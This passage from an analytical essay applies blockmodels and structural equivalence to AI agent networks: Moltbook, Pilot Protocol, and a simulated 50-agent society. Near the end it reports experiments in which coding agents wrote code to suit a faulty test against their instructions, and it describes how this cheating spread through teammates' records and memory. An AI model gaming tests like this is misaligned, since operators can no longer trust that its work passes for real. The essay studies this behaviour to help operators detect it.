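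On the network of shared sub-forums, both models would mainly reproduce the sub-forums' membership lists. Correcting for degree would change little, because agents that post only in the same sub-forum all have the same number of ties. The evidence for the classes would also look much stronger than it is, because a single post in m/general gives an agent nearly 8,000 ties. Fitting a block model to the 12,039 links between agents and sub-forums would represent the evidence more accurately, although most agents have only one link, which provides little information for grouping them.

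### Missing comments and short-lived accounts

Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post from Moltbook's public interface, and no replies to those comments. One post in Li and colleagues' data had 20,209 comments. The records are therefore least complete for the busiest posts. Popular authors look less popular than they were, which would make them harder for a plain block model to separate. Two prolific commenters may also appear to have different contacts only because the interface returned one agent's comment on a busy post and omitted the other's.

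Most accounts had too few ties to show any pattern. The median time between an account's first and last recorded action was 2.48 minutes, and 46.3% of accounts acted only once. Two accounts that each wrote a single comment, both on posts by the same author, are exactly structurally equivalent, but the equivalence is based on only one action by each. An operator could leave out accounts with few actions, but the classes would then describe a small minority, since only 6.7% of accounts performed more than 20 actions.

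The true lifespans are somewhat longer, because accounts that joined late had little time before the collection ended. But the 40 days of data from Zerhoudi and colleagues also show rapid turnover: 92.7% of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions had stopped acting more than two days before the end. A longer log of Moltbook would therefore mostly add new agents rather than more contacts per agent, and it would mix periods with different rules. Agents that joined before and after the limits of 8 February could fall into separate classes only because the later ones were allowed fewer comments on their first day.

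### Who is behind an account

When people tell their agents what to post, the agents' ties partly describe their owners. Li tried to identify such accounts from the timing of their posts. An agent that follows its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person's instructions can arrive at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by the mean interval. Li took a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human steering. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked human-steered and the rest fell in between.

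Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and every agent needed new login credentials afterwards. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that their owners were paying closer attention, though it is only a partial check.

Irregular timing can have causes other than human intervention. An agent that checks the forum every four hours and posts on a random quarter of its visits would have a ratio of √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87, well outside the autonomous range, even if no person intervened. Automated scripts that act in bursts can have ratios above 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of their data. Many of these accounts acted less than a minute apart, which the researchers took as a sign of automation.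 The 36.8% figure is therefore better read as the share of accounts with irregular timing than as the share that people controlled.

Ownership is just as unclear. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that owners had linked their agents to 106,916 accounts on the social network X, with almost exactly one agent per account. Both counts could be right, because one person can open many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71.1% had a default picture and no description. Li also cites reporting that the security hole also let people post as any agent. An account may therefore not represent the same individual throughout, although blockmodels assume that it does.

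Common ownership alone could produce a position. Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in a dataset of 22,020 agents, and that they posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that a single person ran all four. Two of them, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, are also among the top 20 hubs identified by Price and colleagues. The problem may extend well beyond these accounts, since Lu and colleagues flagged 66.1% of agents for at least one sign of being puppets, such as duplicated content or synchronised posting. The test is loose, but removing the flagged agents cut the average size of a thread group from 9.9 to 5.5.

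A plain block model would probably put the four prolific commenters in one class because they all comment so much. A degree-corrected model would do so only if they also favoured the same authors. In either case, one person may control all four accounts, and an operator who treated them as substitutes for one another could lose them all when that person stopped a script.

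## Pilot Protocol: agents whose messages cannot be read

Anyone can read the posts on Moltbook, so a researcher who is unsure what a class means can look at what its members wrote. But Pilot Protocol, a network through which AI agents contact one another directly, encrypts their messages. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) therefore relies on the network's central registry, which records which agents trust each other and the tags some agents use to describe their abilities.

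| | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents | 626 |
| Trust ties between different agents | 1,567 |
| Ties from an agent to itself | 401 |
| Agents with no tie to another agent | 66 |
| Agents with at least one capability tag | 362 |

Calin works for Vulture Labs, which built and runs the network, and says that most of the agents found and joined it without human help. Calin also says that people set up a minority of the agents for testing or research, and that the metadata doesn't show which ones. Readers have to rely on the company's account of how the others joined. The data are a single snapshot from 11 February 2026, early in the network's growth. The network later grew to 250,000 agents, according to The Next Web's *The Web Was Built for Us. The Machines Want Their Own*.

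### What a trust tie records

By default, an agent on Pilot Protocol can't contact another until both sides have agreed to a trust tie. A tie therefore records permission to communicate. The registry's list doesn't show how often, if ever, a pair exchanges messages.

It is also unclear who chose the ties. Calin, who also publishes under the name Teodor, wrote the network's specification, *Pilot Protocol* (Teodor, 2026). Under this specification, a tie forms automatically if both agents ask for it. Otherwise the request usually waits for the receiving agent's operator to approve it. The instructions that agents install, ClawHub's *Pilot Protocol*, include a sample script that approves every waiting request, though the instructions are undated and may differ from the version in use in February. An agent running this script accepts every tie that other agents ask for, so its ties don't show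 which agents it would have chosen.

Every tie is mutual, so regular equivalence has the same problem here as in a workflow where every request gets a reply. If we leave out agents' ties to themselves, its coarsest division has only two classes, the 560 agents with at least one contact and the 66 with none.

### Agents without contacts

The 66 isolated agents are all structurally equivalent because each has the same empty set of contacts, but nothing suggests that they do the same work. A recipe assistant and a code reviewer would both belong to this class if neither had any contacts.

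If the 1,567 ties had been placed between random pairs of agents, only about four agents would have had none. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the isolation, and a plain stochastic block model might well put the isolated agents in a class of their own. But agents can be isolated for many reasons. An agent may have registered an hour before the snapshot, or it may need no partners. The list of ties contains only approved requests, so an agent with ten requests awaiting an answer looks the same as one that never sent any. Isolated agents may also work with others through a different channel.

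A degree-corrected model can't determine which class the 66 agents with no ties belong to. An agent with no ties adds nothing to the number of ties between classes or to the degrees within them, so the model fits equally well whichever class the agent is in. The software will still assign each of these agents to a class, but an operator should ignore those assignments.

Missing ties between whole groups are harder to interpret here than in the monastery, where all 18 monks knew one another and an empty block reflected their choices. Pilot Protocol's *ClawHub to Live Network* reports that 77% of agents are private. These agents don't appear in searches, so others can request a tie only if they already have the address. An empty block between two groups of private agents may mean only that the agents couldn't find each other.

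Some agents form isolated pairs, in which each agent is tied only to the other. The number of these pairs is uncertain because Calin's breakdown of the smaller groups leaves 56 agents unaccounted for. Suppose a writing agent and an editing agent form one of these pairs. They are structurally equivalent under the relaxed version of the rule, even though they may have paired up because their jobs differ. Members of separate pairs have different contacts, so they are only automorphically equivalent. An operator looking for a substitute for the writer would find the editor in its structural class, and members of every other isolated pair in its automorphic class.

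### Agents that trust themselves

Calin suggests three reasons why 64% of the agents have a tie to themselves. The agents may have been testing the procedure, a set-up script may have given them a list of peers that included their own address, or the tie may signal that an agent is ready. Pilot Protocol's *How Hundreds of Agents Autonomously Adopted Pilot* states that agents use self-ties to check their connection, but offers no data. Calin also writes that self-trust has no human analogue. However, Network Repository's *advogato* describes a trust network of free-software developers, launched in 1999, whose members could certify themselves.

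Of the 66 isolated agents, 57 have a self-tie and nine have no ties at all. The analyst has to decide whether to keep self-ties, and the decision changes the classes.

| Rule | Isolated agents, self-ties removed | Isolated agents, self-ties kept |
|---|---|---|
| Structural, strict | One class of 66 | One class of 9, and 57 agents each alone |
| Structural, relaxed | One class of 66 | Classes of 57 and 9 |
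| Automorphic | One class of 66 | Classes of 57 and 9 |
| Coarsest regular | One class of 66 | One class of 9; the 57 join the 560 agents with contacts |

The strict rule separates the 57 agents because each one's only contact is itself, so no two share a contact. Regular equivalence treats an isolated agent that trusts itself the same as the best-connected agent on the network, because each has a contact in its own class.

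Self-ties can have the opposite effect in an isolated pair. If *u* and *v* trust each other and themselves, then out(*u*) = out(*v*) = {*u*, *v*}, and they are equivalent even under the strict rule. If only one of them trusts itself, swapping them changes the network, so they are not equivalent under the structural or the automorphic rule.

Self-ties also distort the number of contacts. Calin compares the registry's average of 6.29 ties per agent with the size of a person's closest circle of friends. The average comes to 6.29 only if each self-tie counts twice, and without self-ties it is 5.01. The most common number of ties in the registry's count is three, which an agent with one real contact and a self-tie would have. In a blockmodel, self-ties fall inside a class however the analyst divides the agents, so they make the members of every class seem more connected to one another than they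 are.

It seems best to remove self-ties from the adjacency matrix and keep them as a label. If nearly all members of a class trusted themselves and few agents outside it did, the operator could ask whether the class shared a set-up script.

### Classes that record arrival order

The registry assigns addresses in sequence, so agents with neighbouring addresses registered at about the same time. Calin reports that such agents tend to trust each other, and compares this with people's tendency to befriend whoever is nearby. The published evidence for this is weak. *626 AI Agents Formed a Social Network on Their Own* lists four ties between adjacent addresses, but with this many agents and ties, chance could produce about five. Calin had the full list of ties and may have seen many more, but did not publish a total or a comparison with chance.

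If the tendency is real, it can produce classes by itself. Suppose agents join one at a time and each ends up trusting the two before it and the two after it. Agent 10 then trusts 8, 9, 11 and 12, while agent 11 trusts 9, 10, 12 and 13. They share two of their four contacts, 9 and 12, whereas agents 10 and 20 share none. A blockmodel of this network would group agents that joined consecutively, even though their functions had no effect on which agents they trusted. Correcting for degree wouldn't help, because nearly every agent has four ties.

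In the same imaginary network, half of the pairs among an agent's contacts also trust each other. The average on Pilot Protocol is 37%, 47 times what Calin would expect in a random network. In its account of how agents adopted the network, the company attributes this clustering to agents choosing partners by capability, but the order in which agents joined could also explain it.

In a real example of classes that follow time, *Large-scale structure of time evolving citation networks* (2007) fitted a two-class model to citations between US Supreme Court opinions. One class contained practically all the cases before 1937, and the other practically all those after. Cases from one period may cite similar precedents because the law changed or because the same precedents were available, and we can't tell which from the classes alone.

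Even the hubs on Pilot Protocol may have joined around the same time. The addresses of the ten best-connected agents are all between 763 and 1,001 (converted from the paper's hexadecimal), and three of them are consecutive (999, 1,000 and 1,001). A class of hubs could therefore also be a class of agents that joined in the same period.

Ties between neighbours could have several causes. One owner may have started a batch of agents with a shared list of addresses, a script may have connected new arrivals automatically, or the company may have deployed a group for testing. If one owner started the batch, its agents might also work on one project. Arrival order would then coincide with function, and an analyst who removed the effect of arrival order would also remove some of the effect of function.

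### Checking the classes against capability tags

The tags, which nobody verifies, are the only public clue to what the agents do. The 362 tagged agents have at most three tags each and use 276 different tags in total. The most common is "analytics", with 72 agents, and 131 tags appear only once. Calin sorts many of the tags into four fields (data, wellness, careers and engineering) by the meaning of the words, without using the ties.

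Pilot Protocol's *Emergent Trust Networks* claims that the ties form five communities that match the agents' capabilities. It reports that one community has 156 agents and 41% of the possible ties among them. These figures are impossible, because they would require about 4,957 ties, more than three times as many as the whole network has.

Calin does not test whether agents with similar tags trust each other, leaving that to future work. That would test for communities, though, and agents in the same position need not trust one another.

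Peel and colleagues' test also works for positions. It groups the nodes by their labels, fits a stochastic block model to those groups and calculates how much information it takes to describe the ties. It then repeats the calculation many times with the labels shuffled. If very few of the shuffled labelings give a description as short as the real one, the labels are related to the ties. The test can detect a relation even when the classes are too weak to detect from the ties alone. This could matter here, because two classes of equal size, with five contacts per agent, can't be detected from the ties alone unless about 72% of contacts fall within the classes.

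But shuffling the tags also breaks any link between tags and arrival order. Suppose one owner registers ten fitness agents in an afternoon and a script connects them. The real tags would match the connections much better than the shuffled ones, even though the agents didn't choose one another for their interest in fitness.

The comparison therefore needs random networks that preserve the effect of arrival order. *Uncovering space-independent communities in spatial networks* (2010) handles a similar problem in geography by estimating how many ties to expect between places a given distance apart. *Detecting network communities beyond assortativity-related attributes* (2014) applies the same idea to other attributes of the nodes. On Pilot Protocol, the distance between two agents would be the gap between their positions in the order of registration.

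1. Remove the self-ties, and sort the tags into broad fields before looking at the ties.
2. Fit a degree-corrected block model to the network, and measure how well its classes agree with the fields among tagged agents that have contacts.
3. Create 1,000 randomised networks by repeatedly choosing two ties, *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, and replacing them with *a*–*d* and *c*–*b*. Accept a swap only if it creates no duplicate or self-tie and the new ties span similar gaps in arrival order to the old ones, for example one of 1 to 5 places and one of 6 to 20.
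4. Fit the model to each randomised network and measure the agreement again.

The swaps change who trusts whom but preserve each agent's number of contacts and the network's number of short and long gaps. If *x* of the randomised networks agree with the tags at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (*x* + 1)/1,001. A small p-value would mean that the classes contain information about declared function that degree and arrival order don't explain.

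A large value would be less conclusive, because the network, like the karate club, may have several good divisions, and the tags may match one that the software didn't choose. Mangold and Roth (2023), in *Quantifying metadata relevance to network block structure using description length*, avoid this problem by calculating the network's description length with the labels as classes. They compare it with the lengths for the best division and for shuffled labels. An operator could do the same, using the randomised networks instead of shuffled labels.

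Agreement with the tags would still not be fully independent evidence of function, because the company says agents searched for partners by tag before asking for trust. If so, the tags helped create the ties. The test also can't check Calin's suggestion that the best-connected agent may be a broker or coordinator, because that agent is one of 264 with no tags.

Recorded registration times could at least replace addresses as a measure of when agents arrived. The April specification provides for a log with the time of each registration and each new trust tie. A researcher could then see whether agents that registered together formed their ties within seconds, as a script would, or over several days.

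## Fifty agents run ten times: whether positions recur

The Pilot Protocol data are one snapshot of a network that formed once, so we can't tell whether an agent with many contacts would have them again if the network started over. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of question in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* by running the same simulated society ten times from the same start.

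The society has 50 agents, all running on the base model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent has a persona, a fixed description of a fictional person, and writes its own memory, which starts empty. The agents have no task. They can post on a public feed, send private messages or talk in group workspaces, and the software wakes any agent that has been idle for 30 minutes. The ten runs lasted about 700 hours in total. They differ only because the model's output is partly random, which also affects when each agent acts.

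### From wide contact to a few lasting pairs

Alisch and colleagues counted two agents as in contact during an hour if either one messaged, mentioned or read the other. Almost all the agents were in contact with others in the first hours, but each was soon in contact with far fewer. A pair that had recently come into contact had a 57% chance of losing it in the next hour, while a pair out of contact had a 1.4% chance of resuming it.

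Pairs that stayed in contact for seven hours in a row usually continued, so the researchers counted such pairs as lasting. An average run produced about 81 lasting pairs out of a possible 1,225, or 3.2 lasting partners per agent. Similar personalities did not predict which pairs would last. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions when they first met were about 1.24 times as likely as average to last, but this information barely improved a prediction based on how much the two talked in that first period.

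### What recurred across the runs

Of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour, 32 were stable across the ten runs. A measure counted as stable if its standard deviation was less than 0.71 times its mean. This threshold is lenient, but the median ratio was only 0.17. The five that failed mostly describe whether similar agents, such as those from the same region, tend to be in contact. Their averages were close to zero, so they could fail even if they varied little.

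Alisch and colleagues also used two baselines to check whether the same pairs formed again. The first gives every pair the same chance of lasting in each run. The second, the degree-preserving baseline, keeps each agent's number of lasting partners in each run but randomises who the partners are.

| Runs in which the pair lasted | Pairs observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected if each agent's number of partners is kept |
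|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| 2 or more | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 or more | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 or more | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Nearly twice as many pairs lasted in four or more runs as the degree-preserving baseline predicts, but these pairs are a small minority. Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one run, 370 lasted in only one.

The excess has appeared only with the original combination of personas and base model. When Alisch and colleagues ran the society ten times on Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more runs, although the degree-preserving baseline predicted 1.9 such pairs. If the effect had been as strong as in the original runs, the chance of seeing no such pair would have been about 2%. Three other sets of personas also showed no excess, but with five runs each, the test would probably have missed even the original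 effect.

### Why a recurring pair is not a recurring position

Most of the stable measures describe the shape of the network, not which agent holds which position. If all 50 agents traded places between two runs, the density and clustering would be the same. Kossinets and Watts found a similar pattern among people in *Empirical Analysis of an Evolving Social Network*, which followed the e-mails of 43,553 people at a university for a year. The distribution of the number of contacts hardly changed outside the holidays, but individuals' ranks within it changed substantially.

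Recurring pairs concern particular agents, but a position depends on an agent's ties to everyone. Two agents could pair up in every run even if one of them is a hub in the first run and has no other partner in the second. Conversely, an agent that has one partner in every run, but a different one each time, may have the same position throughout under regular equivalence, though it would never appear among the recurring pairs.

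The difference between the two baselines is more informative about positions. If an agent's number of lasting partners in one run were unrelated to its number in the next, both baselines should predict about the same number of recurring pairs. But they predict 3.5 and 12.2 pairs in four or more runs, which suggests that the same agents tended to have many partners each time. A plain stochastic block model, which often sorts nodes by degree, might therefore put these agents in the same class repeatedly. For the Llama 4 Scout runs, the baselines predict about 1.5 and 1.9 pairs, so sociability seems to have recurred less there. This evidence is indirect because Alisch and colleagues wanted to remove the effect of sociability and did not fit a blockmodel.

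### How to test whether positions recur

A direct test would fit classes to each run separately, match the agents across runs by persona, and measure how well the two divisions agree. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares pairs of agents. Let *a* be the number of pairs that share a class in the first run, *b* the number that do so in the second, *c* the number that do so in both, and *N* the number of all pairs. Then

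ARI = (*c* − *ab*/*N*) / [(*a* + *b*)/2 − *ab*/*N*].

The term *ab*/*N* is the value of *c* expected by chance. Identical divisions score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and the index can be negative.

Suppose that nine agents without assigned roles organise themselves into the tree of orchestrator, leads and workers in two runs, but lead D and worker E trade places in the second. The two networks have exactly the same shape, so no statistic of the whole network can tell them apart. The regular classes are {A}, {B, C, D} and {E, F, G, H, I} in the first run, and {A}, {B, C, E} and {D, F, G, H, I} in the second. Each run has 3 + 10 = 13 pairs that share a class, out of 36. Seven of these are the same in both runs: B with C, and the six pairs among F, G, H and I. The index is therefore

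(7 − 4.69) / (13 − 4.69) = 0.28.

This is a low score given that seven of the nine agents kept their position. *Dynamic clustering for heterophilic stochastic block models with time-varying node memberships* (2024) uses a simpler measure, the share of nodes in the wrong class after the best matching of class labels. Here that share is two in nine.

The result also depends on the rule of equivalence. If workers F and H swap leads instead, the regular classes don't change and the index is 1. But the structural classes {E, F} and {H, I} become {E, H} and {F, I}, and their index is −0.06. An operator would compare regular classes to see whether agents return to the same kind of job, and structural classes to see whether they return to the same contacts.

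A high index alone doesn't show that agents keep their positions, because it measures only which agents are grouped together. If three coordinators and three assistants all exchanged jobs, the groups would be the same and the index would still be 1. To rule this out, the analyst could fit one model to all the runs, with the same tie probabilities for each class in every run, and count how many agents stay in the same class. Repeating the count with the agents' names shuffled would show how many to expect by chance.

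Low agreement could also arise because agents have too few ties for the classes to be detected reliably. With 3.2 lasting partners per agent, two classes of equal size would be detectable only if at least about 78% of ties fell within them, by the threshold for large networks given earlier. An analyst could estimate the effect of noise by randomly splitting one run's hours into two halves and fitting classes to each. If the two halves disagree as much as two separate runs do, low agreement between runs isn't evidence that positions changed.

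### Swapping personas and memories

If agents do return to the same position, the cause must be something they carry from run to run. In the ten runs, this could only be the persona, because the memories started empty. But an agent that has been running for some time also has a memory, and Alisch and colleagues tested persona and memory separately.

The researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to another run. They combined its memory with the personas of twenty ordinary agents, and its persona with those agents' memories. Copies of the resulting agents took personality tests outside the running society. On a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary agents and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result, the agents given its memory averaged 0.60 and those given its persona averaged 0.57. Every swap used the same authoritarian agent, so the balance between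 persona and memory might differ with another donor.

These tests measured only answers. To study ties, the researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two ordinary agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, then restarted the society for 24 hours. Each account kept its name, persona and list of accounts it followed. Jacquelynn's account, now with Leonard's memory, sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 in a restart without the swap. Of the 1,148 messages, 37% went to Leonard's former partners. The share that went to Jacquelynn's own former partner fell from 100% to 10%.

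Leonard's main partner, Mary, also behaved differently. Without the exchange, Mary sent Leonard's account 574 messages. After it, Mary sent that account none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn's. But Leonard's account still followed Mary, so it kept receiving Mary's public posts and sent 272 messages in reply.

Across four accounts that received another agent's memory and history, the choice between private messages and public posts moved 93% of the way to the donor's, while the choice of partners moved 32%. In two accounts that exchanged personas instead of memory and history, the choice between private and public messages moved 13% of the way. These results come from only two pairs of agents in one society, so they are better evidence that memory can change an agent's ties than of the usual size of the change.

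### How much depends on the base model

The base model has a large effect on how many ties agents form. With the same personas, agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash had 39 lasting partners out of a possible 49, and agents on GLM-4.5-Air had 23, though Alisch and colleagues ran each society only once. When nearly all agents are in lasting contact with each other, structural equivalence can do little to distinguish them.

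The agents in these societies all shared a model. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* mixed two kinds of agent in each network and measured how much each kind sent relative to what it received. When the kinds differed only in base model, the stronger model usually became more prominent. But when prompts made some agents "explainers" and others "verifiers", the explainers were usually more prominent, even if the verifiers ran on a stronger model. The software also offered agents of the more prominent kind as partners more often, which would reinforce an early lead. These results suggest that the same kind of agent can become prominent again, but they aren't evidence that the same individual agent does.

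Agents can also come to behave differently without assigned roles. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different models in a group chat to plan a project. The prompt gave each agent only its own name and the others' names. Two further models labelled every message for behaviours such as leading, agreeing or talking about the group itself, and these labels were used to build a profile of each agent. The table shows the average similarity between profiles, where 1 means the same mix of behaviours.

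| Group | Similarity of profiles |
|---|---|
| Different models, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Copies of one model, neutral names | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

Mixing models therefore made behaviour more varied, but not when the prompt was empty. Removing only the list of other agents left the similarity at 0.56, and removing only the agent's own name gave 0.68, which was not significantly different. A network of who could read whom would put all these agents in one position however differently they behaved, as with a shared message pool. The profiles describe behaviour, and El Kandoussi did not measure whom each agent addressed.

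### What counts as the same agent

Sociologists often think of a position as something that outlasts its occupant. A hospital still has a nurse position after a nurse leaves. Matias and Miele (2015), in *Statistical clustering of temporal networks through a dynamic stochastic block model*, found something similar in 69 sparrows observed over three winters. Only some of the birds were present each winter, but the same communities formed again, partly because returning birds rejoined their old companions.

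A pattern of ties can also be specific to an individual. Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012), in *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, followed students for 18 months as they left school for university or work. Each student divided phone calls among contacts in a characteristic way, which tended to persist even as many of the contacts changed.

With people, it is usually clear who has left and who has stayed. An AI agent has an account, a persona, a memory and a base model, and an operator can change any one of these while keeping the rest. Before fitting a blockmodel, the operator has to decide which of the four defines a row of the matrix.

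The swaps suggest that an agent restarted without its memory would probably stop writing to many of its old partners, but would still receive messages through whatever its account follows. If an operator copies an agent with its memory, both copies may contact the same partners at first, but the partners know only the original account. The copies would then have similar outgoing ties but different incoming ones, so they would not be structurally equivalent.

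The effect of a new base model is harder to predict, because Alisch and colleagues changed the model only for whole societies. An agent that keeps its memory might keep its partners, or it might start contacting nearly everyone, as the agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash did. The safest course is to record every change of account, persona, memory or model, and to treat the agent as a new row after each change until its ties show otherwise.

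### Classes that change over time

Agents may also change position without an operator intervening. Matias and Miele extend the stochastic block model to a series of networks, such as one for each day. Each node has a class in each period, and a node in class *q* has a fixed probability π_qq′ of being in class *q′* in the next period. For example, a worker might have a 90% chance of remaining a worker the next day and a 10% chance of becoming a lead.

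This raises a problem that a single network doesn't have. Matias and Miele give an example with 12 nodes, in which node 1 is always a hub. At first, nodes 2 to 6 form a close community and nodes 7 to 12 are on the periphery. Later, nodes 7 to 12 form the community and nodes 2 to 6 are on the periphery. The other 11 nodes may all have changed class, or they may all have stayed in their classes while the tie probabilities of those classes changed. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so fitting a model that lets class membership and tie probabilities vary freely can't show which is right.

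Their solution is to hold the probability of a tie within each class constant over time, so that a community remains one as nodes move in or out. This works only if the classes have different internal probabilities. In simulations where two classes had the same internal probability, the method grouped the nodes well in each period but often failed to follow the classes from one period to the next. The same difficulty would arise in the nine-agent tree, where no lead delegates to another lead and no worker to another worker, so every class has an internal probability of zero. An operator could instead fix the probability of ties between particular classes, such as from leads to workers, but would have to specify these in advance.

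The model also assumes that, given the classes, the ties in one period don't depend on those in the period before. Lasting pairs violate this assumption. In the society of 50 agents, a pair that had been in contact for seven hours had about a 90% chance of continuing, far above the rate for other pairs. *Online Learning for Autoregressive Multilayer Stochastic Block Models under Stationarity and Non-Stationarity* (2026) makes each network depend on the previous one and handles several relations at once. It can also let both the classes and the tie probabilities change, but this requires stronger assumptions.

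*Embedding Birth-Death Processes within a Dynamic Stochastic Block Model* (2026) allows nodes to join and leave. Its model suits populations whose members inherit a class and keep it, so it might fit agents copied from a template better than the short-lived accounts on Moltbook.

### Choosing the time window

All these models need the log divided into periods, and the length of the periods affects the classes. In *Effects of time window size and placement*, Krings, Karsai and colleagues (2012) studied six months of calls among 2.1 million customers of a Belgian phone company. Short windows mostly captured strong ties within close groups. Longer windows added more weak or accidental ties, such as a call to a dentist, and the average number of contacts was still growing after 180 days. Krings and colleagues conclude that no single window gives the true network.

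They did find a useful way to compare windows. For two consecutive networks with sets of ties E₁ and E₂, they calculated

σ = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|,

which is the share of all ties in either network that appear in both. This share was highest for windows of about 30 days. Very short windows missed many continuing relationships, and very long ones collected too many chance contacts. An operator could calculate σ for windows of an hour, six hours, a day and so on, and start with the length that gives the highest value. The best length for agents may be much shorter than a month, since the pairs in the simulated society formed and dissolved within hours.

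The placement of the window matters too. Krings and colleagues found that holidays changed the phone network noticeably. Among the 50 agents, a window covering the first day would combine the early hours, when most agents contacted many others, with later hours, when contact was mostly in pairs. Two agents could then fall into different classes only because one narrowed its contacts sooner. An operator who clears memories or installs a new base model should also start a new window then, so that no window mixes ties from before and after the change.

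## Cascades and cheating: whether agents in the same position behave alike

An operator who groups agents by their ties usually hopes to learn how they will act. If a worker agent starts to cheat on its tests, the operator must decide whether to check the agents it has been in contact with or the agents in the same position. Sociologists have argued about a similar question for decades, using data on doctors' adoption of a new drug.

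### Doctors and a new antibiotic

In the mid-1950s, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how the antibiotic tetracycline spread among doctors in four Illinois cities. They looked up each doctor's first prescription in pharmacy records and asked the doctors who they went to for advice and who they discussed cases with. Their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) credited much of the drug's spread to conversations between colleagues.

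*Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) reanalysed the data and credited structural equivalence instead. Burt argued that two doctors with the same professional contacts are rivals, so each has a reason to keep up with the other even if they never speak. Both explanations predict imitation between doctors who know each other and share all their other contacts. Only contact predicts it between friends with separate circles, and only equivalence predicts it between strangers with the same circle. Burt found imitation among equivalent doctors but not among doctors in contact. Even so, imitation was not the main reason the drug spread, and doctors' personal preferences had a strong effect.

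Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, questioned both explanations because neither took account of marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for about two mailings a week to every doctor in the country. Van den Bulte and Lilien measured each doctor's exposure to earlier adopters in four ways, two based on contact and two on equivalence. All four measures predicted adoption, but none had a significant effect once they controlled for the monthly volume of advertising. They cite Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain, because of the rain and not because they influence one another.

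Advertising could replace exposure to equivalent doctors in the analysis because both rose as the drug spread. One of the two measures of this exposure had a correlation of 0.80 with Lederle's advertising. With only 121 doctors, the effects of two such closely related causes are hard to separate, so some imitation may still have occurred. The advertising figure was also the same for every doctor in a given month, so it can help explain when adoption sped up, but not why one doctor adopted before another.

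### When equal ties give equal probabilities

Researchers can control the causes of behaviour much better with AI agents. Suppose that agents *u* and *v* run on the same base model with the same prompt, have no memory and read the same messages. The model then receives identical input for both, so for every action *a*,

P(*u* does *a*) = P(*v* does *a*).

Structural equivalence provides part of this, because in(*u*) = in(*v*) means that both agents receive messages from the same senders. They read the same messages if each sender also writes the same text to both and the software presents the texts in the same order. Their outgoing ties don't matter, since an agent's input contains only what it receives. Burt's argument relies instead on rivalry, and he explicitly rejected the idea that equivalent people act alike merely because they hear the same things from shared contacts.

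Agents with the same probability of cheating can still act differently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test, and Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it did so to pass the faulty one. In teams whose shared record was still empty, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round. If every agent had this probability of cheating, two teammates would make the same choice only 56% of the time.

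Automorphic equivalence gives a weaker guarantee. Leads B and D in the nine-agent tree have different workers, but if the two teams start with the same models, prompts and tasks, B and D are equally likely to end up cheating. Once worker E sends B a cheat and H sends D honest work, the leads have different inputs and may no longer be equally likely to cheat. Automorphic equivalence can therefore support a forecast before a run, but it becomes less useful as the run proceeds.

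### Changing the model, the prompt or the memory

Vaid's experiments also show what happens when agents with similar contacts differ in other ways.

| What differs | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Base model, with a teammate's accepted cheat in view | GPT-5.6 Luna 96%, GPT-5.6 Terra 58%, Claude Opus 5.5 0% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, with no cheat in view | 6% without it, 44% with it |
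| Memory of an earlier problem, with no cheat now in view | 32% after an empty record, 70% after an accepted cheat |

The second comparison is slightly confounded, because the agents without the sentence were also told that they were in a team. In the third, the agents had both problems in the same conversation. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 32% and 39%, so most of the effect depended on the full conversation. In the society of 50 agents, swapping two agents' memories also changed whom they wrote to.

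The content of a message matters as well as its sender. When Vaid added a line to the record saying an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. A log of who read whose work would be the same in both cases.

A count of contacts also doesn't describe how the contacts took place. Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026), in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, had six agents meet in groups, where each read the others' arguments and then gave its own view. Every pair met equally often under each of three schedules, so any method that uses only the table of contacts would give the same classes for all three. Yet replacing some three-agent meetings with five-agent ones typically changed average support for a motion by 4.4 percentage points, usually towards the initial majority. Changing which agents met together in the three-agent meetings changed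 it by 2.6 points. These effects are fairly small, but they reflect only a single response, and later rounds could enlarge them.

### Two contacts in ten and twenty in a hundred

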